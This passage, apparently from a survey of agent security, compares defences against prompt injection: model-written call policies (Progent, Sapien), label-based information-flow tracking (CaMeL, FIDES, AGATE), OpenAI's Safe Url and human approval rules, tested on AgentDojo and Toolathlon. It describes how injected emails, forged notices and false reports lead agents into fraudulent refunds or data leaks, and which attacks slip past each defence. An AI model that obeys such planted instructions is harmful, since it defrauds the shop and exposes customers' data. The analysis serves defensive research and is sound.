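Conseca has trouble with requests like "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", because the policy writer can't read the email. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change as the agent learns more. After a tool returns something relevant, a model proposes a revised policy, and this model does see untrusted text. A solver, a program that can prove statements about all possible argument values, then compares the two versions. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the revised policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

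*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

A revision to the policy needs no approval if every call the new policy allows was already allowed by the old one. Any other revision needs a person's approval or must satisfy a rule set in advance. An injection that fools the model therefore can't add a tool without passing one of these checks.

Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent with GPT-4o as the agent, although the test automatically approved every expansion of the policy. The initial policy without revisions cut the rate to 2.5 per cent. Only 6 per cent of revisions were expansions.

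The solver checks whether a revision expands the agent's permissions, not whether those permissions are right. Suppose the shop's initial policy allows one refund of up to 200 euros to customer C-2081. After reading the false email about the breakage scheme, the model might revise this to a refund of exactly 190 euros. The solver would correctly find that the new policy is narrower and allow it. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the privileges the task needs.

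Policies of this kind are still mostly a research idea. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposals for permissions that vary between users. In five of them, a model predicts the policy from context without asking the user for any rules. The five commercial agents they tried in May and June 2026 mostly relied on frequent requests for approval or on an automatic reviewer that users could not inspect or control.

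### A policy that depends on earlier calls

A list of allowed tools does little to protect the refund in the first example. The agent needs `list_transactions` and `send_money`, and with those it can send any amount to anyone. Conditions on the arguments don't help either if they must be fully specified before the agent starts, because the policy writer doesn't know who paid the user.

Sapien, which comes from Google researchers and dates from September 2026, lets a policy refer to the results of earlier calls. In its notation, a policy for the refund might look like this:

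```
list_transactions@history . send_money(
    recipient=PREDICATE(paid_last_week),
    amount=PREDICATE(amount_received))
```

The full stop means "followed by", and `@history` saves the result of the first call. A predicate is a short function that compares a proposed value with saved results and returns true or false. The policy writer supplies the code for both predicates. Suppose that Ben sent the user 40 euros last week and nobody else sent anything. Sapien would then treat an agent's calls as follows:

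| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| pay Ben 40 euros | denied | the agent has not yet read the transactions |
| list the transactions | allowed | Sapien saves the result as `history` |
| pay Eve 40 euros | denied | Eve sent no money |
| pay Ben 400 euros | denied | nobody sent 400 euros |
| pay Ben 40 euros | allowed | both values match |
| pay Ben 40 euros again | denied | the policy contains only one payment |

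This policy is less safe if several people paid. Each predicate in Sapien's grammar checks only one argument, so the policy above would accept any sender together with any amount on the list. An attacker who had sent the user one euro could receive 500 euros because someone else had sent that amount. A tighter policy would require the agent to look up a single transaction and take both the sender and the amount from it, if a tool for that exists.

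Suppose the user also wants the agent to email Ben an explanation based on the file notes.md, and then do the tasks on a to-do list at a particular web address. Code can require the agent to read the notes before it writes the email and can ensure that the email goes to Ben, but it can't check whether the email reflects the notes. For that, the policy can send a yes/no question to a language model that is given only the notes and the draft.

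The to-do list is a different problem because the policy writer can't predict which tools the tasks will need. Sapien's policy allows the agent to fetch that one page and leaves a gap for the steps that follow. Once the agent fetches the page, the policy writer receives its text as a new instruction and fills the gap. If a task on the page is to forward Acme's invoice to the accounting department, the new rules allow the agent to forward one message, which must be an Acme invoice it found in the inbox, to that department's address. The agent may switch between independent tasks on a list, but it must still follow the order of steps within each task.

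Filling the gap exposes the policy writer to outside text. Tiffany and colleagues argue that a user who tells an agent to follow a list has in effect made the list part of the request. Someone who can edit the list doesn't need prompt injection and can just add a malicious task. That seems right, but it doesn't help the shop with the forged notice about faulty lamps. If a staff member says "Do what this notice asks", Sapien would write a precise policy that allows the five fraudulent refunds.

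### Testing with an agent the attacker controls

Most tests of a defence plant an injection and count how often the agent carries it out, so part of any good result may come from the model's own resistance. Tiffany and colleagues removed this effect by assuming the model was compromised. For each attack, they asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assumed that the attacker could get a "yes" to every yes/no question, and that a gap filled from text the attacker controlled would permit everything.

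The researchers paired AgentDojo's user tasks with its attacker goals to get 949 attacks. Toolathlon, a suite of 108 longer tasks in more realistic software, has no attacker goals, so they wrote 212 attacks for it themselves. An attack counted as blocked if the policy forbade a tool the attack needed. It counted as successful if the policy allowed AgentDojo's own attack sequence, or if a language model found a way to carry out the attack under the policy. The researchers settled the remaining cases by hand, so a few of the attacks counted as blocked may be ones that neither a model nor a person managed to complete.

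For comparison, they had a model write a tool allowlist for each task.

| Test | Models | Blocked by allowlist | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks | four | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 of those attacks | four | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The allowlist does well on AgentDojo because most attacks there need a tool that the task doesn't, as ToolFence's results showed. On Toolathlon, the researchers chose goals that an attacker could reach with the task's own tools. The shop's false refund also needs only the task's own tools, so the Toolathlon rows are a better guide for the shop. They are still not an estimate of how many real attacks Sapien would stop, because that depends on which goals real attackers choose.

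Progent's 1.0 per cent attack success rate on AgentDojo isn't directly comparable with the 5 to 7 per cent of attacks that Sapien fails to block. Progent's test used actual injections, about 60 per cent of which GPT-4o resisted with no defence, whereas Sapien's test doesn't count the model's own resistance.

### What gets past the policy

Semantic attacks, like the false report about the lamps, make up 82.1 per cent of the successful attacks against Sapien on AgentDojo and 84 per cent on Toolathlon. In one Toolathlon attack, the user wants a walking route across a campus, and the attacker wants it to lead the student through dangerous construction zones. In another, the user wants a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker wants to turn a candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation to hire.

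The interview attack uses the right tool to write to the right file, a call the task requires. Only the text of the summary is wrong. If the interviewers had recorded their decision in a separate field, code could compare the summary's verdict with it. In free text, an interviewer might write "I'd pass" or "not this time", and an honest summary could express the same verdict in many other ways. A predicate that requires particular words will reject honest summaries, but without that requirement it will allow the false one. The route is harder still to check, because the building work may not appear in any data the agent has.

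Two features of the test affect these shares. One AgentDojo goal only requires the agent to say a certain sentence in its answer to the user. This involves no tool call, so no policy on tool calls could prevent it. That goal accounts for 36 per cent of the successes on AgentDojo, and leaving it out reduces the semantic share there from 82 to about 72 per cent. The researchers also assumed that every yes/no question fails, so they included attacks that such a question might have stopped in practice. They didn't measure how often an attacker could fool the model that answers.

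Imprecise policies, which could have been written more tightly in Sapien's language, account for 16 per cent of the successful attacks on Toolathlon and 1.8 per cent of those on AgentDojo. Some policies let the agent write to a whole folder when they should have named the file. One specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but let it set any new recipient. Another misspelt the name of an argument and so left the real one unrestricted. Software could catch that mistake by comparing the policy with the tool's schema.

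The remaining 16.1 per cent on AgentDojo arise because the policy writer often leaves read-only tools unrestricted, since it can't predict which pages or files the agent will need to read. One attacker goal is to make the agent visit a web address the attacker has chosen. Such a visit can cause harm, as Paul's attack on Claude's web tool showed. Restricting reading would block these attacks, but the agent would then fail at tasks that require it to visit unexpected pages.

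Since predicates can't judge meaning, the yes/no questions matter, and so does how much the model answering them reads. Sapien shows it only the relevant values, which limits the hostile text it might see. But some conditions, such as "the customer confirmed the booking", depend on a whole conversation. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) used 50 simulated airline tasks to test a model that reads the whole conversation before approving a call. With no check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all four trials on 72 per cent of the tasks. The model that read the conversation raised this to 78 per cent, while coded checks on the arguments lowered it to 58 per cent by blocking legitimate changes.

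When Kang and colleagues hid the dialogue from a similar checker based on GPT 5.4, it allowed no changes in 104 runs that required one. Their study is mainly about following company rules, so it provides little evidence about text that an attacker has planted. In the shop, a checker that read everything would also read the customer's false story.

### The cost in completed tasks and time

Sapien prevents few legitimate tasks. With Sapien, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than they did with no policy, depending on the model. On the full Toolathlon suite, the success rate with Sapien was within 4 per cent of the unrestricted agent's. In the smaller test with four models, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it.

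Most failures happened because the policy writer guessed wrongly about data it hadn't seen. One predicate required "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database had "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, agents recovered from 84 per cent of denials within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 denied calls led to an allowed one, because the denied call was often the one that would have completed the task, such as a call to change a payment amount.

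An allowlist can block a legitimate task that a more detailed policy would allow. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. The allowlist left out `send_email` because it could leak data, so when the list asked for a reply, the task failed. Sapien waited for the list and then allowed an email only to the person who had sent it.

Most of the added delay comes from writing the policy. This took 43 to 100 seconds per task on AgentDojo, depending on the model, and raised the average task time from 12–62 seconds to 66–144. On Toolathlon, writing the policy took 148 seconds, and the average task time rose from 548 to 679 seconds. Filling a gap took another 74 to 196 seconds. Once the policy exists, a coded check takes less than a millisecond.

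The shop's staff make the same few requests all day, so the shop may not need a new policy each time. A person could write one policy for "answer the email about this order", and software could insert the order number. Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing policy templates to save time, and Tsai and Bagdasarian accept that agents with narrow purposes may not need a language model to write their policies. A template would also remove the risk that the model misunderstands a routine request. Model-written policies are more useful for a general assistant, whose owner may ask for almost anything.

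### One model guarding another

Rules written by one language model can protect another, even if both are equally easy to deceive, as long as the attacker's text never reaches the model that writes the policy. In Sapien's tests, each run used the same model as policy writer and agent. The policy writer also has a smaller job, since it only translates one request into rules, while the agent works through dozens of steps and might lose track of the goal.

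*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, by Noor and Jiang (2026), shows what can happen without this isolation. They tested a defence that learns its rules from attacks the agent encounters. A single planted instruction led the defence to adopt a rule so broad that the agent completed 18 of 50 legitimate requests, down from all 50.

The tools' documentation, which Tiffany and colleagues assume is accurate, is a weak point in the isolation. Many agents use MCP tools written by outsiders, who could put an injection in a tool's description. Six of the systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed treat third-party tools as possible sources of attack. The shop wrote its own six tool descriptions, so its risk is lower.

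*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that a compromised agent could plan around Conseca's policies, and that Conseca assumes the policy writer is safe. Sapien's evaluation addresses the first objection by measuring how often such an agent can succeed. The second objection also applies to Sapien, because its tests assume that the policy writer follows its instructions.

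The model that answers yes/no questions can't be isolated in this way, since it has to read text that may be hostile. But its answer is only one of several conditions. If an attacker tricks it into approving the email to Ben, the email still goes only to Ben, and the agent still can't send a second one. The other conditions limit the damage when the harm would come from a wrong recipient or amount. They help little against a false report, because the question about the text may be the only protection.

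### Vague requests

A policy can't be more precise than the request behind it. If the user says "handle my inbox", almost any email tool might be necessary, so Sapien writes a broad policy. If the user says "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains messages from two Bobs, the policy allows a reply to either Bob, one of whom may be an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues propose that future versions detect such requests and ask the user to clarify.

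In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in agents. They gave seven models the same tasks in precise, moderately specific and vague wording, and counted the tools each model called. The models called almost exactly the tools they needed when the wording was precise, and about 2.7 times as many when it was vague. The researchers counted a tool as needed only if a literal reading of the task required it, so users might have welcomed some of the extra calls.

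They explain the pattern as a response to unequal costs. A model that minimises its expected cost should call a tool if the chance that the task needs it exceeds

*cost of an unnecessary tool ÷ (cost of an unnecessary tool + cost of a missing tool)*

If leaving out a needed tool is nine times as bad as including an unnecessary one, the threshold for including a tool is a 10 per cent chance that it is relevant. When a request is vague, many tools meet that threshold. Zhang and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and don't claim that models compute it.

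The reasoning may also apply to policy writers, though the study didn't test them. Users see a task fail when a permission is missing, but an unnecessary permission goes unnoticed until someone exploits it. Policy writers can still be too cautious, as the allowlist that withheld `send_email` shows.

The shop can avoid much of this vagueness by having staff start each job from a form with a field for the order number. A policy for "Answer the email about order 4417" can be limited to one order and one customer, while a policy for "Clear the support inbox" would have to allow refunds to anyone who had written in.

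### Mistaken policies

Even a clear request can produce a wrong policy. A person who reviews the policy may catch the error. When people reviewed Progent's initial policies and every proposed expansion, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. Sapien is meant to work without such reviews. Mellafe Zuvic would reject all three systems because he allows no part of a policy to come from a model's output.

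The shop can meet most of his concern by keeping its fixed gateway and running a call only if both policies allow it. The model-written policy can then only restrict what the gateway allows. If it is too broad, the gateway's 200-euro ceiling still applies. If it is too strict, a legitimate refund fails and staff have to pay it by hand.

Progent supports fixed rules alongside the model-written policy for each task, and it checks the fixed rules first. It uses the task's policy only when no fixed rule explicitly allows or forbids a call. The shop should therefore write its ceiling as "forbid refunds above 200 euros", which leaves smaller refunds to the task's policy. If it wrote "allow refunds of up to 200 euros" instead, the false 190-euro refund would pass without being checked against the task's policy, and a mistaken task policy could allow a refund of 5,000 euros because no fixed rule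 would forbid it.

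## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

The shop still can't reliably keep one customer's data out of an email to another, because a gateway that compares wording misses data the model has rephrased. Information-flow tracking labels data when it enters the system and carries the labels over to everything made from it, so the check before a call can use the labels instead of the wording.

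### Integrity and secrecy labels

An integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced a piece of data. A secrecy label records who may read it. Suppose software combines two values *a* and *b* into a new value *c*, such as a reply that draws on a complaint and an order record. The labels combine like this:

*c is untrusted if a is untrusted or b is untrusted*

*readers(c) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)*

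A single sentence from a stranger therefore makes the whole reply untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read the result. Some systems use more levels of trust. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) ranks five sources, from tool descriptions (lowest) to the operator's instructions (highest), and gives mixed data the rank of its least trusted source.

Each call must then satisfy two rules. Untrusted data may not determine a consequential call or its key arguments, and data may be sent only to people allowed to read it.

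If the software applies the labels without gaps, the first rule gives a guarantee called noninterference. If the agent runs twice on the same request, with a different email from a stranger each time, everything labelled trusted must come out the same. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved a version of this for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and checked the proof by computer. Their version allows the email to affect whether the program finishes, but not the trusted results it produces.

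### A labelled trace

A staff member asks the shop's agent to reply to the new email about order 4417 and include the delivery details. The order belongs to customer C-2081, but the email comes from Eve, who claims to be that customer and asks for the reply to go to her "new address", eve@mail.example. Eve once bought a light bulb from the shop, so her address is on file and the shop's gateway would allow the reply.

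| Step | Resulting data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the staff member makes the request | order number 4417 | trusted | anyone |
| `read_email` | Eve's message | untrusted | anyone |
| the model picks out the address | eve@mail.example | untrusted | anyone |
| `lookup_order` | name, street and delivery date | trusted | staff and C-2081 |
| the model writes a reply from the message and the record | the draft | untrusted | staff and C-2081 |

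The agent now proposes `send_email` with Eve's address and the draft. The call breaks both rules, because Eve's address came from an untrusted message and she isn't allowed to read C-2081's details. If the address had come from C-2081's record instead, the call would have satisfied both rules.

The draft would still be untrusted, so the shop has to classify only the recipient, not the text, as a key argument. If the text also had to be trusted, the agent could never write a reply that drew on a customer's email.

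The same labels stop the agent from telling a customer where his neighbour lives. The neighbour's address keeps its label even if the model describes the house or translates the street name.

The trace depends on software knowing which data the model used at each step. Software doesn't know this in an ordinary agent, because the model reads the whole conversation and any word may influence any output. LLMbda therefore gives a conversation the combined label of every message in it. If the shop's agent ran in a single conversation labeled this way, everything it proposed after reading Eve's email would be untrusted, including an address copied correctly from the order record. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid this by keeping outside text away from the model that proposes calls.

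### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti, the first author of AgentDojo, published CaMeL with other researchers in 2025. It builds on Willison's dual-LLM pattern of 2023, in which one model plans without reading untrusted text and another reads the text but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension, describes how CaMeL works:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
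2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls itself.
3. When the program needs something from an email, the interpreter gives the text to the second model, which returns a value.
4. The interpreter stores the value with tags, which serve as its labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, written as a Python function, that decides whether the call may go ahead.

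For the complaint about the broken lamp, the planning model might write this:

```
email  = read_email(order="4417")
broken = ask_reader("Does the customer report damage?", email)
order  = lookup_order(order="4417")
if broken:
    issue_refund(customer=order.customer, amount=order.price)
```

The paragraph about the 190-euro breakage scheme has no effect on the refund amount, because the program takes that from the order. If the program had asked the second model how much to refund, the answer would be tagged as untrusted, and a policy could reject it.

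Whether the refund happens still depends on the email. Both arguments of `issue_refund` are trusted, so a policy using tags that track only data would allow the call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that such tags aren't enough for every program, and notes that CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags whatever depends on a branch. In strict mode the refund would count as untrusted, and a policy that requires trusted refunds would deny it. That would stop the agent from paying refunds for honest complaints as well as false ones.

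### FIDES

FIDES comes from Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). CaMeL's planning model writes a program before the agent reads anything, whereas FIDES keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses its next call after each result. In the shop, it would work roughly like this:

1. Every tool result arrives with an integrity label and a secrecy label.
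2. The planner, the software that runs the loop, can hide an untrusted result in a variable. The main model then knows that an email exists but doesn't see its text.
3. A separate model can read the hidden text and answer a question about it.
4. If the planner reveals the text to the main model, the conversation becomes untrusted.
5. Before each consequential call, fixed code checks the labels and denies the call if untrusted text could have influenced it or if private data would reach the wrong person.

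FIDES also has an optional exception for answers with few possible values, such as yes or no. An attacker who controls a choice among *n* values can convey at most log₂ *n* bits, so he can't send a bank account number. But even a few bits can be worth a lot of money. The one-bit answer to "Did the parcel arrive?" is worth 180 euros to the customer with the coffee machine. FIDES's own evaluation did not use this exception.

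### Later tests on AgentDojo

The FIDES paper reports that the system performed a wide range of AgentDojo tasks securely with a modest loss in utility. Two injections succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation. In 2026, other researchers confirmed through tests that label checks stop nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks, but found that the checks can reduce task completion far more than the FIDES paper reports.

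Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with Randori, an agent they wrote in LLMbda. They ran each of 16 user tasks three times without an attack and each of 144 task-attack pairs three times. Some of the CaMeL runs under attack didn't finish, so the last column has different totals.

| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
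| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack even with its policies off. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a call that would never appear in a program written for the user's task, so writing the program first is usually enough to stop the attack. Only the other 47 pairs test the labels. Switching the policies on stopped the last few attacks but cut completed tasks by almost half.

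Randori seems to avoid this loss, but it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. It also lets the planning model endorse untrusted data by relabelling it as trusted, provided the model writes the endorsement into the program before the agent reads any outside data. When Garby and colleagues removed that option, Randori completed 26 tasks with MiMo-v2.5, fewer than before but more than CaMeL's 18. With only 16 different tasks, each of these completion rates is uncertain by about 19 to 27 percentage points either way. The ranking of the two systems is therefore less certain than the drop in completed tasks under CaMeL's policies, which appeared with both models.

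Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, compared FIDES's policy with their own provenance policy on all four AgentDojo environments, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Their policy checks whether the user asked for a call's effect and whether the call's target comes from an acceptable source. It can allow the call even after the model has read untrusted text. In the results below, every agent also used a simple defence built into AgentDojo, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

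| Added defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| tool allowlist for each task | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

The two policies stopped about the same share of attacks, but the agent completed almost twice as many tasks with the provenance policy. FIDES's rule is still useful because the tested attacks were fixed in advance, and denying every consequential call after exposure to untrusted text also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet.

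Palumbo and colleagues also tested the policy under harsher conditions than FIDES was designed for. They applied it to AgentDojo's ordinary agent, whereas FIDES's own planner can hide untrusted text so that the conversation stays trusted. This difference probably explains much of the gap between their figure of 33 per cent and the "modest loss" in the original paper.

Some of the loss in completed tasks would remain with any design. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, another system with label rules, which completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. According to the TypeGuard paper, many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

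Palumbo and colleagues also tested a narrower rule that blocks fewer legitimate actions. It denies an email only if all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta hold: the email goes to an outsider, untrusted text has influenced it, and the agent has read sensitive data. With GPT-4.1-mini, the rule stopped the theft of a secret document in all five trials and still let the agent send a harmless report each time. An instruction not to leak data failed in all five trials. In the shop, this rule would stop the agent from sending C-2081's details to Eve, but it doesn't apply to refunds.

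### False values and forged documents

A program fixed in advance keeps an email from adding steps, but the email can still contain false information. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that dual-LLM designs in general don't necessarily protect against manipulated data. In the shop, the second model might correctly report that the customer says his coffee machine never arrived. A policy that lets this answer trigger a refund would pay customers who lie, but blocking the refund would make every customer with a lost parcel wait for a person.

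Both successful attacks on Randori used the same user task, in which the user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori's planning model had endorsed the contents in advance, because it couldn't do the task otherwise. Without the endorsement, the software blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked payment of a genuine bill.

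With its policies off, CaMeL twice failed to stop an attack in a similar task, where the user wants the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named. This let the file's contents determine the agent's steps, which the dual-LLM pattern is supposed to prevent.

Garby and colleagues see the forged payment as a "semantic limit" of information-flow defences. A label can record that text came from a file, but a genuine bill and a forged one in the same file get the same label. Distinguishing them requires judging what the text means.

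As evidence, they cite four independent systems, Randori, CaMeL, FIDES and tacit, that leave the same cases unsolved. In fact, the cases only partly overlap. The payment directed by a document accounts for Randori's failures and one of CaMeL's two. CaMeL's other failure is a travel task in which the agent quotes hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo counts the attack as successful because the answer contains the attacker's text. Tacit's only failure has the same cause, as does one of the two failures that the FIDES paper sets aside as outside its policies' scope. All four systems also ran on AgentDojo, so they faced the same tasks. The argument about the genuine and the forged bill is convincing without this evidence.

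More precise labels sometimes help. If a lamp manufacturer signs its notices cryptographically, the shop could label signed notices as trusted and reject the forged one that asks for five refunds. But a signature cannot show whether a customer is telling the truth about his parcel.

When the risk is a false report, a label can at least show readers where the information came from. The summary of complaints that the lamps are dangerous is untrusted because it draws on strangers' emails. The shop can't ban untrusted text from a summary of complaints, but its software could print "based on unverified customer emails" at the top. The managers might then check the complaints before they cancel the supplier's contract.

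### Tracking across calls and sessions

Labels help only as long as the software keeps them. If the shop's database stores a changed bank account number without its label, a later session will treat it as the shop's own data. To prevent this, the shop would need to store a label for each field of a customer's record.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, present a gateway that tracks where data came from across sequences of calls. In their example, an agent reads a maintenance guide with an instruction to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a public internet record. Reading a file and updating a record are both routine, but the value is the server's password. AGATE therefore separately checks who authorised each call and where its data came from.

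To answer the first, AGATE keeps a ledger of approvals. Each approval covers one exact set of arguments in one session, expires, and can be used a limited number of times. If the model changes the recipient, it needs a new approval. An email claiming that a colleague has already approved something has no effect, since only the operator's settings and real approval events count.

AGATE stores short, hashed fragments of the text that the agent reads, along with file paths, and searches for matches in later calls that send data out. Because it looks for actual copies, it can miss data that the model has reworded. FIDES instead treats everything the model has read as data it may have used, and so blocks many harmless calls.

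In one test, a rewritten argument got past the data check. Matching also flagged innocent copying. For example, an agent that summarises a document and sends the summary to a colleague naturally reuses some of the document's wording. Of 11 harmless file-processing tasks, 6 had at least one denial.

AGATE works with three existing harnesses (DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode and OpenClaw) without changes to their code. How much it can block depends on which calls each harness lets it intercept.

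### Safe Url

ChatGPT's Safe Url is a much narrower check. When an agent opens a web address, the site's owner receives the full address, so an attacker may try to get the model to request one that contains private data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how Safe Url guards against this.

OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before the agent opens an address automatically, software checks whether that exact address is in the crawler's index. If so, the agent may open it. Otherwise, the software warns the user or tells the agent to try another site.

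This check avoids the hard part of information-flow tracking because the software doesn't need to know what the model has read. An address that the crawler found independently is very unlikely to contain information from the user's conversation. OpenAI prefers this check to a list of trusted sites for two reasons. A trusted site can redirect the agent to an untrusted one, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

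According to OpenAI, the mechanism covers navigation and bookmarks in Atlas, and searches and navigation in Deep Research. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, an outside researcher's account of the technical paper, calls the mechanism a significant improvement. It adds that small leaks remain possible because an agent's choice among public addresses can convey information. The researcher also worries that some OpenAI developers may forget to use the mechanism, since its earlier version was missing from the macOS and iOS apps.

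Safe Url protects only against data leaving through web addresses, and OpenAI says Safe Url doesn't make a page's content trustworthy. The shop's agent has no browser, so a comparable check would let it send only replies that staff had written in advance. Those replies can't contain another customer's address, but the agent couldn't use them to explain much about a broken lamp.

### Assigning the labels

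Someone has to decide which data to trust. In an order record, the shop writes the price, but the customer types the delivery note. If the shop marks the whole record as trusted, a customer can give the agent instructions through the note, but if it marks the whole record as untrusted, the agent can't use the price to set a refund. The shop therefore needs to label each field, and whoever adds a field later has to remember to label it.

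The software that carries labels forward can also have bugs. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter dropped the untrusted tag when a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text. LLMbda's proof rules out such errors in its own interpreter, but LLMbda still relies on developers to label sources correctly and put checks on the dangerous tools. Even when the labels are correct, small amounts of private information can leak, because an outsider may learn something from how long a call takes or whether the software refuses it.

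Endorsement lets the agent do useful work again but leaves a gap in the protection, so it matters who may endorse what. Randori leaves the decision to a model, and nothing stops that model from endorsing everything. The shop could instead write its own endorsements, so that it knows which false claims it may end up paying. For example, it might accept a customer's statement that an item arrived broken if the order was under 50 euros, and send larger claims to a person.

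### Adoption by late 2026

In May, Microsoft (2026) added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers. FIDES labels text for integrity and confidentiality, carries the labels through tool calls automatically, and checks them before a sensitive tool runs. Microsoft calls the feature experimental. It also says most agents in production rely on a defensive instruction to the model or an improvised allowlist.

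This is the closest full tracking has come to general use. As of October 2026, no maker of a widely used assistant appears to have announced that its product tracks labels through everything the agent does. Judging by the utility figures, this is probably because a company would find it hard to sell an assistant that refuses half the tasks its competitor completes. By contrast, users rarely notice a check like Safe Url, because it interrupts them only when an address is unfamiliar. The shop would lose less utility with full tracking, because its agent does a few known jobs and its developers can decide in advance which fields each job may use.

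## Deciding which calls a person must approve

If the shop takes customers at their word only for orders under 50 euros, a person has to decide the larger claims. A person can find out things that no rule can check. A staff member can ask the courier for a photograph of the delivery before paying the claim for the missing coffee machine, or phone the customers who described scorched tables before the report on the lamps goes to the managers.

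A person can also tell whether an unusual call is wanted. Any rule that compares prices would flag a 200-euro refund on a 38-euro lamp, but a manager may have promised it to a customer whose table the lamp damaged.

These advantages disappear if the reviewer sees only the tool and the amount, because he can do little more than repeat the gateway's comparison. The shop has to decide which calls to send for review, what to show the reviewer, who reviews them, and what happens if nobody answers.

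### Which calls to send

The shop could ask for approval under any of these conditions:

- Severity: the agent calls a powerful tool, here `issue_refund` or `update_customer`.
- Untrusted data: text from an outsider has influenced the call.
- Irreversibility: the shop can't undo the call, as with a payment or a sent email.
- Departure from the request: the call doesn't serve what the staff member asked for.

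The table applies each trigger to the six kinds of harmful call. "Yes" means only that the call reaches a person, who may still approve it.

| Harmful call | Severity | Untrusted data | Irreversibility | Departure from request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value: a refund for a coffee machine that arrived | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Wrong data: a neighbour's address in an email | no | yes | yes | no |
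| False content: a report that lamps cause fires | no | yes | no | no |
| Sequence: a new bank account, then a refund | both calls | both calls | the refund | no |
| Repetition: 300 refunds of 190 euros | yes | yes | yes | only if one narrow request led to all of them |
| Delegated instructions: five refunds from a forged notice | yes | yes | yes | no |

Requiring approval whenever a call depends on untrusted data would catch all of these harms, but it would also send almost every honest reply and refund for review, because the agent's job is to answer strangers. Requiring approval only when a call departs from the staff's request would catch very few of them, because they arise while the agent is doing what the staff asked. This rule would catch a refund proposed while the agent was summarizing complaints, but a task-specific policy could block that refund without a person's review.

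Combining triggers works better. The shop could require approval for refunds above 50 euros that rest on a customer's word, and for every change of bank account. A person would then review the coffee machine refund and the five refunds from the notice, but not the refund for the 38-euro lamp. An email would need review only if it contained data that its recipient isn't allowed to read. Repeated claims would remain a problem, because a reviewer who receives 300 believable ones separately may see nothing odd about any of them.

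### How often people approve

The best figures on approval come from coding agents, which can ask permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 per cent. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

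A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since most of the commands are probably harmless. To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop examining requests after approving many.

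The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real programmer. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these prompts with its own automatic reviewer. But its usage data are consistent with that result. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

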